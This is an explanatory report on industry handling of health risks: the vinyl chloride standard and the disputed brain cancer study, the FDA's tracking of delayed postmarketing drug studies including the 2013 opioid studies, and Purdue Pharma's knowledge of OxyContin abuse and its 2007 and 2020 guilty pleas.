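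The plastics industry challenged the standard in court and lost in January 1975. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice who heard the case for a federal appeals court, accepted that the right limit was "on the frontiers of scientific knowledge" but thought the animal evidence supported a low one. He also found that "nothing was done" despite warnings since 1949.

Industry had forecast that the 1 ppm standard would cost up to $90 billion and eliminate about 2 million jobs. An analysis in 2000 estimated the actual cost of compliance at $278 million. American plants made about 4.4 billion pounds of PVC in 1974, so the highest forecast came to about $20 per pound of annual output and the actual cost to about 6 cents.

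Only about 6,500 people worked in the plants that made vinyl chloride and PVC. The forecast of job losses therefore makes sense only if those plants closed and the many businesses that used PVC could find no substitute. Instead, manufacturers sealed leaks, improved ventilation and cleaned reactors with high-pressure water, and the industry went on growing.

### The missing brain cancer deaths

The dispute then moved to whether vinyl chloride also caused cancer outside the liver. In 1973 the MCA had commissioned a study of workers' deaths. *Mortality Study of Workers in the Manufacture of Vinyl Chloride* (Tabershaw and Gaffey, 1974) covered 8,384 men with at least a year's exposure. Their overall death rate was only 75 percent of the national rate, but people with jobs are healthier than the population as a whole, which includes those too ill to work, and many of the men had started recently.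 The study still found more brain cancers than expected among the most heavily exposed.

Wagoner (1974), in *NIOSH Testimony by J. K. Wagoner, August 21, 1974*, presented the Senate with an analysis that excluded newer workers. It covered 930 men at two plants who had worked there for at least five years and had started at least ten years earlier. They had 31 cancer deaths, 57 percent more than the 19.74 expected from national rates. Four of the deaths were from brain cancer, compared with an expected 0.73.

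Investigators from OSHA and NIOSH later counted 23 brain tumour deaths among more than 7,500 men who had worked at Union Carbide's plant in Texas City, about twice the normal rate. The industry's study included only one of those deaths, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Making a cancer cluster disappear*, which draws on some 200,000 internal industry documents.

Plant managers, not the consultants, decided in the early 1970s which workers counted as exposed. Managers at Texas City left out men who were not stationed full-time in a vinyl chloride department. One was Leuvell Malone, who oiled machinery all over the plant and died of a brain tumour in 1979. When the industry updated the study, the rules let companies remove men later found not to have been exposed, but not add men later found to have been exposed.

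In 1981 Union Carbide's scientists concluded that at least four of the dead men had been exposed. One of the scientists, Rob Schnatter, proposed revising the list, and a colleague wrote back, "No, we are not adding people to the cohort." Susan Austin, an epidemiologist at the company, warned in a memo that the rules "could lead to substantial bias".

Omitting exposed workers from a study need not bias it if the people who draw up the list do not know who has died, because they will omit healthy and dead men in about the usual proportion. Union Carbide knew who had died by the time of the update. The Center found no evidence that the company had removed any brain cancer victim who was on the original list, and Schnatter and a colleague had disclosed the four exposed men in a 1983 article.

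A few deaths mattered because the final result was so close to the threshold for statistical significance. Mundt, Dell and colleagues (2000), in *Historical cohort study of 10 109 men*, found 36 brain cancer deaths, compared with 25.29 expected from state death rates. The standardised mortality ratio (observed deaths divided by expected deaths, times 100) was therefore 142, or 42 percent more deaths than expected. By convention, an excess is statistically significant if the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies above 100. The interval was reported as 100 to 197, but the lower end was 99.7 before rounding, so the excess narrowly missed significance.

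The first row below is the published result, and the other rows show how it changes as missing workers are added back. Every 400 men added also raise the number of expected deaths by about one.

| Workers in the study | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 36 | 25.29 | 142 | 100–197 |
| One more death | 37 | 25.29 | 146 | 103–202 |
| Three more deaths | 39 | 25.29 | 154 | 110–211 |
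| Three more deaths and 400 more men | 39 | 26.29 | 148 | 105–203 |
| Everyone at Texas City | 58 | about 36 | about 161 | 122–208 |

One extra death would make the excess statistically significant. With three extra deaths, the industry could have added more than 900 other exposed men and still had a significant result. The last row is a rough estimate because its expected deaths are based on the government's finding of a doubled rate, and the two studies cover different years. It also assumes that everyone at the plant breathed vinyl chloride, which Dow, the current owner, disputes.

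A significant excess would still not have proved that vinyl chloride was the cause. Mundt and colleagues concluded that the relation between vinyl chloride and brain cancer "remains unclear". They saw no steady rise in brain cancer with longer exposure, and between 1983 and 1995 there were 14 deaths from it against an expected 12.2. But among men with at least 20 years' exposure there were nine deaths, nearly three times the expected number.

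Dow told the Center that the study would have included any Texas City worker who met its criteria, whatever he died of. That is true of the criteria as written, but the critics object to the criteria themselves. The American Chemistry Council, as the MCA is now called, pointed out that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had also found no established link to brain cancer, citing inconsistent studies and small numbers. The agency had relied partly on the industry's study. In *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research* (2005), Price, a lawyer for the council, cited seven articles since 1997 as evidence against the view that vinyl chloride causes cancers in several organs.

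### The dispute among historians

Much of this history became public through William Baggett, a Louisiana lawyer who sued some 30 companies and their trade association for conspiracy on behalf of a worker's widow. The companies sent him hundreds of thousands of documents. Another law firm asked Markowitz and Rosner to find out whether the papers contained anything, and the two used them in *Deceit and Denial* (2002). Its main chapter on vinyl chloride takes its title, "Evidence of an Illegal Conspiracy by Industry", from the 1973 document. Markowitz told PBS that the industry was determined to keep the story "as quiet as possible for as long as possible". Baggett's case was settled without a verdict on whether there had been a conspiracy.

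When Markowitz became an expert witness for another sick worker, the chemical companies hired the business historian Philip Scranton to answer him. In a 41-page critique, Scranton accused Markowitz and his co-author of quoting selectively, of writing about "the industry" when there were only individual companies, and of breaking their profession's ethical code. He made the ethical charge partly because they had suggested reviewers for their manuscript and knew who the reviewers were. The companies also subpoenaed five of the eight reviewers.

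The Nation, which sided with Markowitz and Rosner, replied that university presses often ask for such suggestions. Roy Rosenzweig, a vice president of the American Historical Association, told the magazine that he saw no violation of the association's standards. In *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians*, published by History News Network, Markowitz and Rosner replied that the companies were using historians' taste for complexity to obscure their own guilt. Some reviewers called the subpoenas harassment, but another reviewer, David Kotelchuck, disagreed. He considered the book scientifically sound, but told The Chronicle of Higher Education that the industry "wishes to defend itself".

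Mary Graham, who was not involved in the lawsuit, made a more useful criticism in *Reducing toxic risks*, her 2003 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. She called it a valuable and carefully documented history but objected to its picture of industry as "a deceitful monolith", noting that some plastics manufacturers had wanted more work on safety standards than their trade association would support. She also noted that the authors openly acknowledged having worked for plaintiffs' lawyers.

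Dow's toxicologists published their results and argued for a limit of 50 ppm, which is hard to reconcile with a single industry-wide plot, and the notes of the NIOSH meeting weaken one of the more damaging claims about that meeting. But Scranton's argument that there were only individual companies fits 1972 and 1973 poorly, because those companies had signed a joint secrecy agreement and sent a joint delegation to the government. His complaints about peer review don't change what the documents contain. In *The Trials and Tribulations of Two Historians*, Rosner and Markowitz (2009) direct readers to a website with his critique, their defence and thousands of pages of the companies' papers.

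## Drug safety studies that are delayed or never finished

The FDA can order drug companies to study a product's dangers even after it has gone on sale, whereas no law obliged the makers of vinyl chloride to find out whether it caused cancer. A company can seldom refuse such an order, but it may be able to avoid the research by putting it off for years. The FDA publishes how many of these studies run late, but its totals do not separate justified delays from stalling.

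### Why some questions wait until after approval

The FDA often approves a drug and asks for more research, because waiting for all the answers would leave patients without useful drugs. Trials before approval can miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a company that tests it on 3,000 people has about a 26 percent chance of seeing even one case. It would need to test about 30,000 people to raise that chance to 95 percent, and a single case would not prove that the drug caused it. The early trials may also have left out whole groups of people, such as children.

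A postmarketing requirement (PMR) is a study that a company must by law do after approval. A postmarketing commitment (PMC) is a study that the company has agreed to in writing but is not legally required to do. The FDA has set an average of 299 PMRs and 84 PMCs a year since 2018, according to its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, published in April 2026 and covering the fiscal year that ended in September 2024.

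### How the FDA sets and tracks a study

The FDA can order a safety study only if it concludes that reports of side effects and its own surveillance system will not be enough to assess the risk. To order a clinical trial, it must also conclude that cheaper research, such as a study of medical records, would not be enough.

The company usually proposes the timetable, and FDA reviewers judge whether it is prompt enough. According to the FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2023), the timetable normally has three deadlines: for the final protocol, the last patient's last assessment, and the final report. The company must report its progress every year, and the FDA gives each study one of seven labels.

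| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | The study has not begun and is not yet due to begin |
| Ongoing | It is under way and on schedule or ahead of it |
| Delayed | It is behind its original schedule |
| Terminated | The company stopped early and has not sent a final report |
| Submitted | The FDA has the final report |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has told the company that it has met the obligation |
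| Released | The FDA has excused the company, because the study is no longer feasible or useful or the drug's application no longer exists |

The FDA counts a study as delayed if it is behind its original schedule, even if the agency has agreed that the company needs more time. For research in children, however, an extension replaces the original deadline. Once a company submits the final report of any study, the FDA counts that study as on schedule, even if the report came in years late.

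A study may be listed as "released" because the drug is no longer sold and the answer no longer matters, because the FDA has replaced the study with a better one, or because nobody managed to do the research, which leaves the question open.

### Powers before and after 2007

Until 2007 the FDA could require research after approval in only three situations. The first was accelerated approval, in which the agency accepts early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The second was when companies had not yet studied a drug in children. The third was when the agency had approved a drug on animal evidence because testing it on people would be unethical, as with a treatment for anthrax. Any other safety study needed the company's agreement, including the heart trial of Vioxx that Merck considered in 2000.

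The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 let the agency order companies to study any known or suspected serious risk of a drug, at approval or later if new safety information appears. A company that misses a deadline breaks the law unless it can show good cause. The FDA can send a warning letter or treat the drug as misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship across state lines. It can also fine the company up to $250,000 per violation. If the violation continues after written notice, the fine starts at $250,000 for the first 30 days and doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in any one proceeding.

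A company would have to ignore the FDA for nearly a year to reach the maximum fine of $10 million, and a drug with sales of $1 billion a year brings in that much in less than four days. A misbranding charge is a far greater threat to the company, but it could also deprive patients of a drug they need.

The FDA's annual report counts late studies but not the warning letters or fines that followed, so it doesn't show how often the agency uses these powers. The agency says it seeks voluntary compliance through a warning letter before it takes enforcement action. It also sought voluntary compliance with a separate duty to post trial results on a public registry. In March 2026 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers who appeared to have missed the deadline for posting them.

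In December 2022 Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval. The FDA can now require the trial to confirm a drug's benefit to be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report on that trial about every 180 days instead of once a year, and they commit an offence if they fail to pursue it diligently. The FDA also has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the company does not confirm its benefit.

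### The backlog and the current figures

When the 2007 law took effect, companies had not finished 1,636 studies that they were required to do or had promised the FDA they would do. The FDA's *Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* shows that by late 2024 companies had fulfilled 1,194 of them (73 percent) and the FDA had released companies from 408 (25 percent). The other 34 were still open after 17 years, and 18 of those were delayed.

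Much of the early backlog was waiting for the FDA, so the companies were not solely responsible for the slow progress. At the first annual review, the FDA's drug centre was tracking 1,551 of the studies. Only 225 were delayed, but for 565 the company had sent its final report and the FDA had not yet closed the file.

By coincidence, 1,636 postmarketing requirements (PMRs) were also open in September 2024, though nearly all of them were newer. The FDA found that 70 percent were on schedule. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, concluded from this that most manufacturers had met their obligations. That is too generous, because 616 of the 1,147 studies on schedule had not started.

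The share running late depends heavily on why the FDA ordered the study:

| Reason for the requirement | Open | Behind schedule | Share behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety risk | 885 | 218 | 25% |
| Use in children | 620 | 252 | 41% |
| Accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% |
| Approval on animal evidence | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,636 | 489 | 30% |

Following one year's requirements over time is more informative than a snapshot, which mixes old studies with new ones. The FDA set 316 postmarketing requirements (PMRs) in fiscal 2018. Six years later, companies had fulfilled 112 (35 percent), another 75 (24 percent) were delayed, and the FDA had released companies from 64 (20 percent). The rest were pending, in progress or awaiting review. The FDA cites this group as an example when it writes that companies have fulfilled "most" of the PMRs from earlier years, although they had fulfilled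 only about a third of these. Companies fulfilled 69 of the 100 postmarketing commitments (PMCs) from the same year. This does not show that voluntary commitments work better than requirements, because the PMRs include studies in children, which often cannot begin until research in adults is complete.

A study of clinical trials by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues, published in JAMA Network Open in July 2026, had much more favourable results. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that they examined 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 and found 88 safety or efficacy trials that companies had to do or had promised. Companies had completed 76 (86 percent) by the end of 2023, and the results of 67 were public by the end of 2025.

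The results for these 88 trials are hard to compare with the FDA's figures. Over eight years the FDA would have set well over 2,000 postmarketing requirements, including laboratory studies and studies of medical records, so the 88 trials are a small and possibly unrepresentative part. The FDA also does not count a requirement as fulfilled until it has reviewed the completed trial's report.

Siebert and colleagues found that companies published 75 percent of the completed safety trials and 94 percent of the efficacy trials. Doctors therefore had less chance of seeing the results most likely to warn them. But there were few trials. The percentages would fit about 20 safety trials with five unpublished, and publishing four of those five would have closed the gap.

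### Whether the 2007 law brought earlier warnings

These studies are meant to help the FDA act sooner when a drug turns out to be dangerous. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues looked for that effect in 560 new drugs approved between 2001 and 2019, following them through 2024. They recorded how long the FDA took to withdraw each drug for safety reasons, add or strengthen a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a label), or issue a safety communication.

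The FDA took such action on 130 of the drugs. It acted within five years on 21 percent of those approved before the law took effect and 14 percent of those approved afterwards. After adjusting for differences between the drugs, the researchers found no statistically significant change in the time to the first action. Their best estimate was a 60 percent reduction, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from an 85 percent reduction to a 7 percent increase. This range is too wide to show that the law made no difference.

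Among drugs on which the FDA acted within five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The drop was significant, but the comparison leaves out every drug whose dangers took longer to emerge. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* quotes the researchers' suggestion that another part of the law could explain the drop. Under that provision, the FDA has been able since 2007 to impose a label change if negotiations with the company fail.

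The FDA also acted sooner on drugs that had a required study from the start. The studies may have uncovered the problems, or the FDA may have ordered studies of drugs it already had reason to worry about. Doernberg and colleagues did not design their research to establish cause.

### The opioid studies ordered in 2013

The FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, in 1995. By 2012 American pharmacies were dispensing 263 million opioid prescriptions a year. That May, experts at a federal workshop voiced concern about high doses and long treatment. In September 2013 the FDA ordered the makers of extended-release and long-acting opioids, including OxyContin's maker Purdue Pharma, to measure the risks of long-term use.

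The FDA's letter to the companies, *Labeling Supplement and PMR Required*, set five requirements. The main one was to estimate how often patients with chronic pain misused the drugs, became addicted, overdosed or died. Three others were to develop reliable ways of detecting these problems, since researchers needed agreed measures to count them. The fifth was a clinical trial on whether taking opioids for a year or more makes people more sensitive to pain, a condition called hyperalgesia that may lead patients to take higher doses. The companies also had to weigh the risks against how well the drugs worked.

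The companies formed a consortium to do the work. After outside experts commented on the plans at a public meeting in May 2014, the FDA decided that the research needed more separate studies. In 2016, when three of the five final reports were already overdue, it released the companies from all five requirements and replaced them with eleven, which it set out in *Release from Postmarketing Requirement*.

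| Subject | Final report due under the 2013 order | Due under the 2016 order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, abuse and addiction | June 2018 | March 2020 | FDA presented results in May 2025 |
| Overdose and death | June 2018 | September 2019 | FDA presented results in May 2025 |
| Questionnaires and interviews to detect misuse and addiction (three studies) | November 2015 | January 2016 to May 2017 | Used in the main study of addiction |
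| Finding overdoses in medical records | November 2015 | December 2016 | Used in the main study of overdoses |
| Finding addiction in medical records | November 2015 | January 2017 | Not used in the main studies |
| Patients who collect prescriptions from several doctors or pharmacies (three studies) | November 2015 | June 2017 to December 2018 | Not used in the main studies |
| Trial of long-term use and hyperalgesia | February 2017 | August 2019 | Still to come in July 2025 |

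The replacement also reset the original schedule for every study. The FDA then measured the hyperalgesia trial against a 2019 deadline, so missing the first deadline no longer made it "delayed". The FDA says that eleven requirements were easier to track than five broad ones, and that the new studies used better measures. Both reasons are credible, but the agency could have kept counting from the old dates.

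The FDA's advisers received the results of the two main studies for a meeting in May 2025, more than five years after the last revised deadline. In its briefing for the meeting, the FDA (2025) reported that about 22 percent of patients who had recently begun long-term opioid use misused the drugs within a year, meaning that they took them for pain but not as prescribed. About 9 percent took them for a non-medical effect. Between 1.4 and 5.8 percent developed moderate to severe addiction, depending on the group and on whether researchers counted symptoms that arose from taking the drugs for pain. Over five years, about 1.5 percent of patients in three privately insured or managed-care groups overdosed, compared with about 4 percent in a group on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

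The delay made these figures less useful. Much of the overdose study covers years before doctors began prescribing fewer opioids and before the recent changes in the wider opioid crisis, so the FDA asked its advisers how far the findings still applied. It also warned that many patients had dropped out of the study, which could bias the estimates.

In July 2025 the FDA ordered new warnings about long-term use on opioid labels. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, called the change "long-overdue." In the announcement, the agency acknowledged that the original application for OxyContin lacked data on long-term use for many of the patients who later took it.

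The hyperalgesia trial has gone worst. According to the FDA's records, the companies completed a protocol in November 2014, yet the agency's advisers met to discuss the trial's design in April 2023. In July 2025, nearly nine years after the trial's first completion deadline, the FDA wrote that a randomised trial "will address" the risks and benefits of long-term use. HCPLive (2025) reported that there were still no adequate, well-controlled studies of whether opioids work over the long term.

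This trial threatened sales more than any other required study. The labels already warned of addiction and overdose, so the two main studies could only measure known dangers, whereas the trial could show that long-term treatment does not work or makes pain worse. The companies therefore had a motive to stall, but the trial was probably also the hardest study to run, since patients in severe pain may be reluctant to be randomly assigned to stay on their medicine or stop it for a year. In its published history, the FDA does not accuse the companies of stalling, and it spent years revising the plans itself.

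### Stalling or real difficulty

Critics can point to a financial incentive for delay. If a drug earns $500 million a year and a required study has a 10 percent chance of ending its sales, each year of delay is worth about $50 million to the company, five times the largest fine the FDA can impose in one proceeding. This estimate leaves out the lawsuits that may follow if the drug proves dangerous, and a company that expects a good result has reason to hurry. Siebert and colleagues recommend stronger oversight and better incentives to report on time, but they do not accuse companies of bad faith.

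The FDA emphasises that some delays are justified. Recruiting patients is often difficult once a drug is on sale, because they can get it from their own doctor without risking a placebo. Siebert and colleagues also attribute delays partly to scientific complexity and slow peer review.

Studies in children are late more often than any other kind, although a disappointing result in children would seldom endanger sales to adults. The delays are therefore more consistent with difficulty or neglect than with fear of the results. Orders also seem to lead to some trials that companies would not otherwise run, even when companies are slow to obey them. *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication* (Mezher, 2019) describes research showing that, without a requirement or commitment, companies rarely run further trials of a new drug for the use the FDA first approved.

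The FDA's 2023 guidance, which is still a draft, sets out how the agency would decide whether a delay is acceptable. It applies only to the safety studies that the 2007 law introduced. To establish good cause for a delay, a company must show that the problem directly caused the missed deadline, that it was outside the company's control, and that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it when the timetable was set.

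A company would probably have good cause if a new warning on the label scared off volunteers, if a rival treatment appeared, or if the FDA was slow to comment on the protocol. It probably would not have good cause if it ran short of money or staff, if the responsible employee left, or if it could not find healthy volunteers for a simple test. A company that bought the drug from another company cannot use not knowing about the study as an excuse.

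The test is sensible, but because the company proposes the timetable, it can ask for more time than it needs and still finish on schedule. The FDA's reviewers can object, but they usually know less than the company about how quickly it could recruit patients.

Recruitment records would help show whether a company avoided a safety trial or had real difficulty running it. Companies already have to tell the FDA how many people have joined a required trial and what problems they have met. If a company opened few clinics for a safety trial while quickly filling another trial that could expand the same drug's market, the delay was probably not bad luck. Researchers could also check whether late studies have worse results for the drug than on-time studies of similar size and difficulty. Internal documents can reveal a motive directly, as the slide about a heart trial of Vioxx partly did.

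The FDA could fairly easily publish more of this evidence. Its online database already includes explanations of the studies' status. Under the draft guidance, the agency also tells each company in writing whether it accepts the reason for a missed deadline, but its annual report gives justified and unjustified delays the same label. If the FDA published those decisions alongside the explanations, outsiders could at least see how many of the 218 late safety studies were delayed for reasons the agency accepted.

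## Purdue Pharma's claim not to have known of OxyContin abuse

When the FDA ordered the opioid studies in 2013, Purdue Pharma had been selling OxyContin for 17 years. It had launched the drug with a label suggesting that the tablets were less likely to be abused, but no clinical study had shown this. Its executives later said that they had not heard of any particular problem before early 2000. Purdue companies pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2007 and 2020, but neither plea fully establishes what the company knew in the 1990s.

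### The sentence on the label

OxyContin tablets release oxycodone, a narcotic about as addictive as morphine, over 12 hours. In December 1995, the FDA approved a label stating that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". *Origins of an Epidemic*, Meier's (2018) investigation for the New York Times, cites an internal Purdue report from that year that described the FDA's decision as "so valuable" that the claim could become the drug's main selling point.

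The claim rested on the theory that drug users prefer a quick rush, which a slow-release tablet does not give. Purdue Pharma (2017), answering questions from the radio programme Marketplace, cited several published studies in support. In one, a slow-release version of the sedative alprazolam appealed to people less than the ordinary version. The FDA also had a practical reason to believe the theory. In *Statement by John K. Jenkins, M.D* (2002), an FDA official told a Senate committee that Purdue had sold MS Contin, a slow-release morphine tablet, for many years "without significant reports of abuse and misuse".

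The theory applied only to tablets swallowed whole. Crushing an OxyContin tablet releases all the oxycodone at once. The FDA knew this and put a warning on the label, but Jenkins said nobody had suggested that crushing would become widespread.

In the *Agreed Statement of Facts* for its 2007 plea, Purdue acknowledged that it had no clinical studies showing OxyContin to be less addictive or less prone to abuse than other painkillers. An FDA reviewer who compared OxyContin with ordinary oxycodone in October 1995 found the two equivalent and wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." In one test, which the agreed statement does not date, Purdue found that a drug user could crush a 10 mg tablet, stir it into water and draw about 68 percent of the oxycodone into a syringe.

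The alprazolam study suggests that Purdue could have compared the appeal of slow-release and fast-release oxycodone, so the company avoided this research. Purdue says that the FDA proposed the sentence on the label and required no studies to support it. Robert Reder, who negotiated the label for Purdue, testified that he had never discussed adding the idea with the agency and had not asked why it appeared, because "it seemed obvious".

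Marketplace suggested to Purdue Pharma that focus groups had influenced the label. A draft from December 1994 lacked the sentence, and a version from August 1995 contained it. Between those dates Purdue had held focus groups with 40 doctors, some of whom worried about the drug's potential for abuse. The company denied that the groups had influenced the label, which is plausible because the FDA itself believed the theory. It is harder to excuse Purdue for leaving the theory untested over the next five years while its sales force used it to sell the drug.

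### What reached the company before 2000

Purdue's chief medical officer, Paul Goldenheim, testified in 2001 that for OxyContin's first four years on the market "we did not hear of any particular problem". The company says it first learned of the problem in February 2000, when Jay McCloskey, the US Attorney for Maine, reported widespread abuse in his state. By 2017 it was saying, more carefully, that it had learned then of abuse "beyond what was expected". Some abuse is expected with any drug in Schedule II, the most tightly controlled class of approved medicines. The FDA's experience supports the company's timing, since Jenkins told senators that the agency first received reports of widespread abuse in about 2000.

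Federal prosecutors in Virginia reached a different conclusion after a four-year investigation. In a confidential 120-page memo in 2006, they recommended felony charges against the chief executive Michael Friedman, the general counsel Howard Udell and Goldenheim. The memo, which Meier obtained, describes the following evidence.

| Date | What the company received or wrote | Drug concerned |
|---|---|---|
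| May 1996 | Udell and Richard Sackler, a member of the family that owned Purdue, receive an article on how drug users extract morphine from the tablets | MS Contin |
| 1996 | A Purdue scientist reports finding mentions of the drug on the "internet underground drug culture scene" | MS Contin |
| 1997 | Purdue learns of abuse in Australia and New Zealand | MS Contin |
| 1997 | An email shows Purdue knows the drug is becoming a popular topic online | OxyContin |
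| 1997–1999 | Sales representatives use "street value", "crush" or "snort" in 117 notes on visits to doctors and others | Not specified |
| March 1998 | Udell sends seven Sacklers a memo on abuse of the drug in Vancouver | MS Contin |
| Early 1999 | Udell writes that Purdue has found "references to abuse of our opioid products on the internet" | Not specified |
| 1999 | Richard Sackler, then Purdue's president, hears of chat rooms where users describe snorting the drug | OxyContin |
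| 1999 | A Florida sales representative writes, "I feel like we have a credibility problem with our product" | OxyContin |
| June 2000 | A marketing executive recalls hearing such news about an older drug "all the time and from everywhere" | MS Contin |

Most of the items dated before 1999 are about MS Contin, which weakens the boldest version of the case against Purdue. *JUST UNSEALED* (Posner, 2020) published a separate six-page Justice Department memo from October 2006 that also recommended felony charges. Posner writes that prosecutors had determined that senior executives knew of OxyContin's abuse problems within months of its launch. The items that Meier dates to 1996 do not show that executives knew this early.

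Reports of MS Contin abuse undermined OxyContin's label, because the FDA had believed that slow release reduced abuse partly on the basis that MS Contin, a slow-release morphine tablet, had seen little. In 1998 a Canadian study of street prices found that MS Contin sold for more than any other prescription opioid, with a tablet that cost $1 in a pharmacy selling for up to $40. Brian Goldman, a doctor who was then a paid speaker for Purdue, wrote in an accompanying editorial that this "should ring alarm bells". Purdue did not send the study to the FDA or tell its sales representatives about it. A company spokesman replied that it had no duty to, and that everyone already knew morphine could be abused. But the study showed that drug users particularly wanted the slow-release tablets, the opposite of what OxyContin's label led doctors to expect.

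The evidence about OxyContin itself is strongest for 1999, when the company also learned of arrests, a pharmacy robbery and a man who told police that he preferred to crush and sniff the tablets. The 117 sales notes are hard to weigh without knowing how many notes the representatives wrote in total, and some may have mentioned crushing only to warn against it. When an executive proposed a crisis plan after a Florida doctor's arrest, Friedman answered, perhaps sincerely, that this "has not been a repetitive pattern or something new". Defence lawyers gave prosecutors material that they said proved the three men had not known of significant abuse before early 2000.

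The memo presents the prosecutors' side, and no court has tested it. Even so, Goldenheim's statement to Congress is hard to reconcile with the company's emails, whether or not he had seen them. Friedman forwarded the June 2000 email to Udell and asked, "You want all this chat on email?", which suggests that he worried about the written record.

### The felony plea of 2007

After meeting Purdue's lawyers in Washington, senior Justice Department officials declined to support the felony charges against the executives. Andrew Good, who represented Goldenheim, later said that the government brought no charge of false testimony or concealment "because none of that happened". Former officials told Meier that John Brownlee, the US Attorney in charge of the case, was upset by the decision, although he testified in 2007 that the lesser charges were appropriate.

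In 2007, the US Attorney announced that the Purdue Frederick Company and top executives had pleaded guilty (*The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty*). Purdue Frederick was an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, which continued to sell OxyContin. When Corporate Crime Reporter asked why the affiliate had entered the plea, the company did not answer.

Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead, a felony. A drug is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading, and the law counts brochures and similar sales material as labelling. The company admitted that from December 1995 to June 2001 some of its supervisors and employees had promoted OxyContin as less addictive, less subject to abuse and less likely to cause withdrawal than other painkillers.

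According to the agreed statement, they taught sales representatives that oxycodone was hard to extract from the tablets, though the company's own test had shown otherwise. Representatives told some doctors that OxyContin gave no "buzz" and could "weed out" addicts. At a training session in December 1998, a pharmacist hired by Purdue showed sales managers a graph in which OxyContin kept blood levels of the drug much steadier than other opioids did. Purdue had real clinical data on these levels but did not use them for the graph.

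Purdue agreed to pay $600 million. The fine was only $500,000, the legal maximum. Most of the rest was a $276.1 million forfeiture, $160 million to settle federal and state claims, and at least $130 million for private claims. OxyContin had brought in about $2.8 billion during the period of the offence. Brownlee told the Senate in *Statement of John L. Brownlee* (2007) that the $600 million equalled 90 percent of the company's profit on the drug in those years.

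In *Opinion and Order*, Jones, the judge who accepted the pleas, observed that courts hearing private lawsuits against Purdue had consistently found that plaintiffs could not prove the misbranding caused their injuries, even after extensive discovery.

### Withdrawal data that Purdue did not publish

The plea also revealed a case in which Purdue controlled research. The company had run a study of OxyContin in patients with osteoarthritis, who took scheduled breaks from the drug. In January 1997 it told the FDA that 28 of them (26 percent) had symptoms during the breaks, such as nervousness and insomnia, but that no investigator had reported "withdrawal syndrome".

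In February 1999 a British affiliate sent Purdue an analysis listing eight patients in the study whose symptoms might have come from withdrawal. The affiliate cautioned that some might simply have been in pain again, but advised that it was safer to report too many cases than too few. Purdue employees then helped draft a journal article, published in March 2000, which concluded that patients on less than 60 mg a day could stop without gradually reducing the dose. Purdue sent the article to its whole sales force that June.

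A second internal review, in February 2001, listed 11 patients with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked whether the data were worth writing up or "would this add to the current negative press". A supervisor decided against writing them up. Between the review and the end of June, the company gave sales representatives 10,615 more copies of the article.

In July 2026 Andrew Kolodny, a doctor who has testified for people suing opioid makers, and seven others asked the journal, now called JAMA Internal Medicine, to retract the article. Two of the article's authors signed the request, though one of them, Roy Fleischmann, has since changed his mind. Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won’t retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no ‘falsification’* reports that the journal refused because it saw no fabricated or falsified data.

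The article did report nervousness and insomnia during the breaks, which supports the journal's position. But readers did not learn that company reviewers had linked some of those symptoms to withdrawal. The advice about stopping abruptly depended on there being no such link. Other researchers have cited the article 247 times.

### Guilt without proof of knowledge

Friedman, Udell and Goldenheim each pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding, which requires no proof of knowledge or intent. Prosecutors therefore did not need to show wilful blindness, which courts can accept in place of knowledge. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager is guilty of the company's violation, even without knowing of it, if he had the responsibility and authority to prevent it or promptly correct it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *United States v. Park* (1975) to the president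 of a supermarket chain that kept food in a rat-infested warehouse.

Ignorance was no defence to the charge, but what the three men knew still mattered when Jones decided on their punishment. The charge carried up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. The men had said they did not agree that they personally knew of everything the company admitted. Jones called prison a close question, but ruled it out "in the absence of government proof of knowledge". He sentenced each man to three years' probation and 400 hours of community service. Together they paid $34.5 million, of which Friedman paid $19 million.

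Critics called the outcome either too lenient or too harsh. In *Why Drug Company Executives Haven't Really Seen Justice* (2018), Meier recalls Senator Arlen Specter complaining of a "total disconnect" between the company's felony and its executives' misdemeanours. Defence lawyers argued in a paper for the American Bar Association that it was unfair to convict executives of a company's crimes without proof of fault. Jones rejected the complaint that politics had won Purdue a lenient deal. He was sure that Brownlee and the career prosecutors would not have allowed it.

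### The three felonies of 2020

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* reports that Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three felonies on 24 November 2020. One was a conspiracy to defraud the United States and to help pharmacies dispense Purdue's opioids without lawful prescriptions. The other two were conspiracies to pay illegal kickbacks. Purdue paid two doctors through its speaker programme between 2009 and 2017 to prescribe more of its opioids, and in 2016 it paid Practice Fusion, an electronic health records company, to recommend its opioids.

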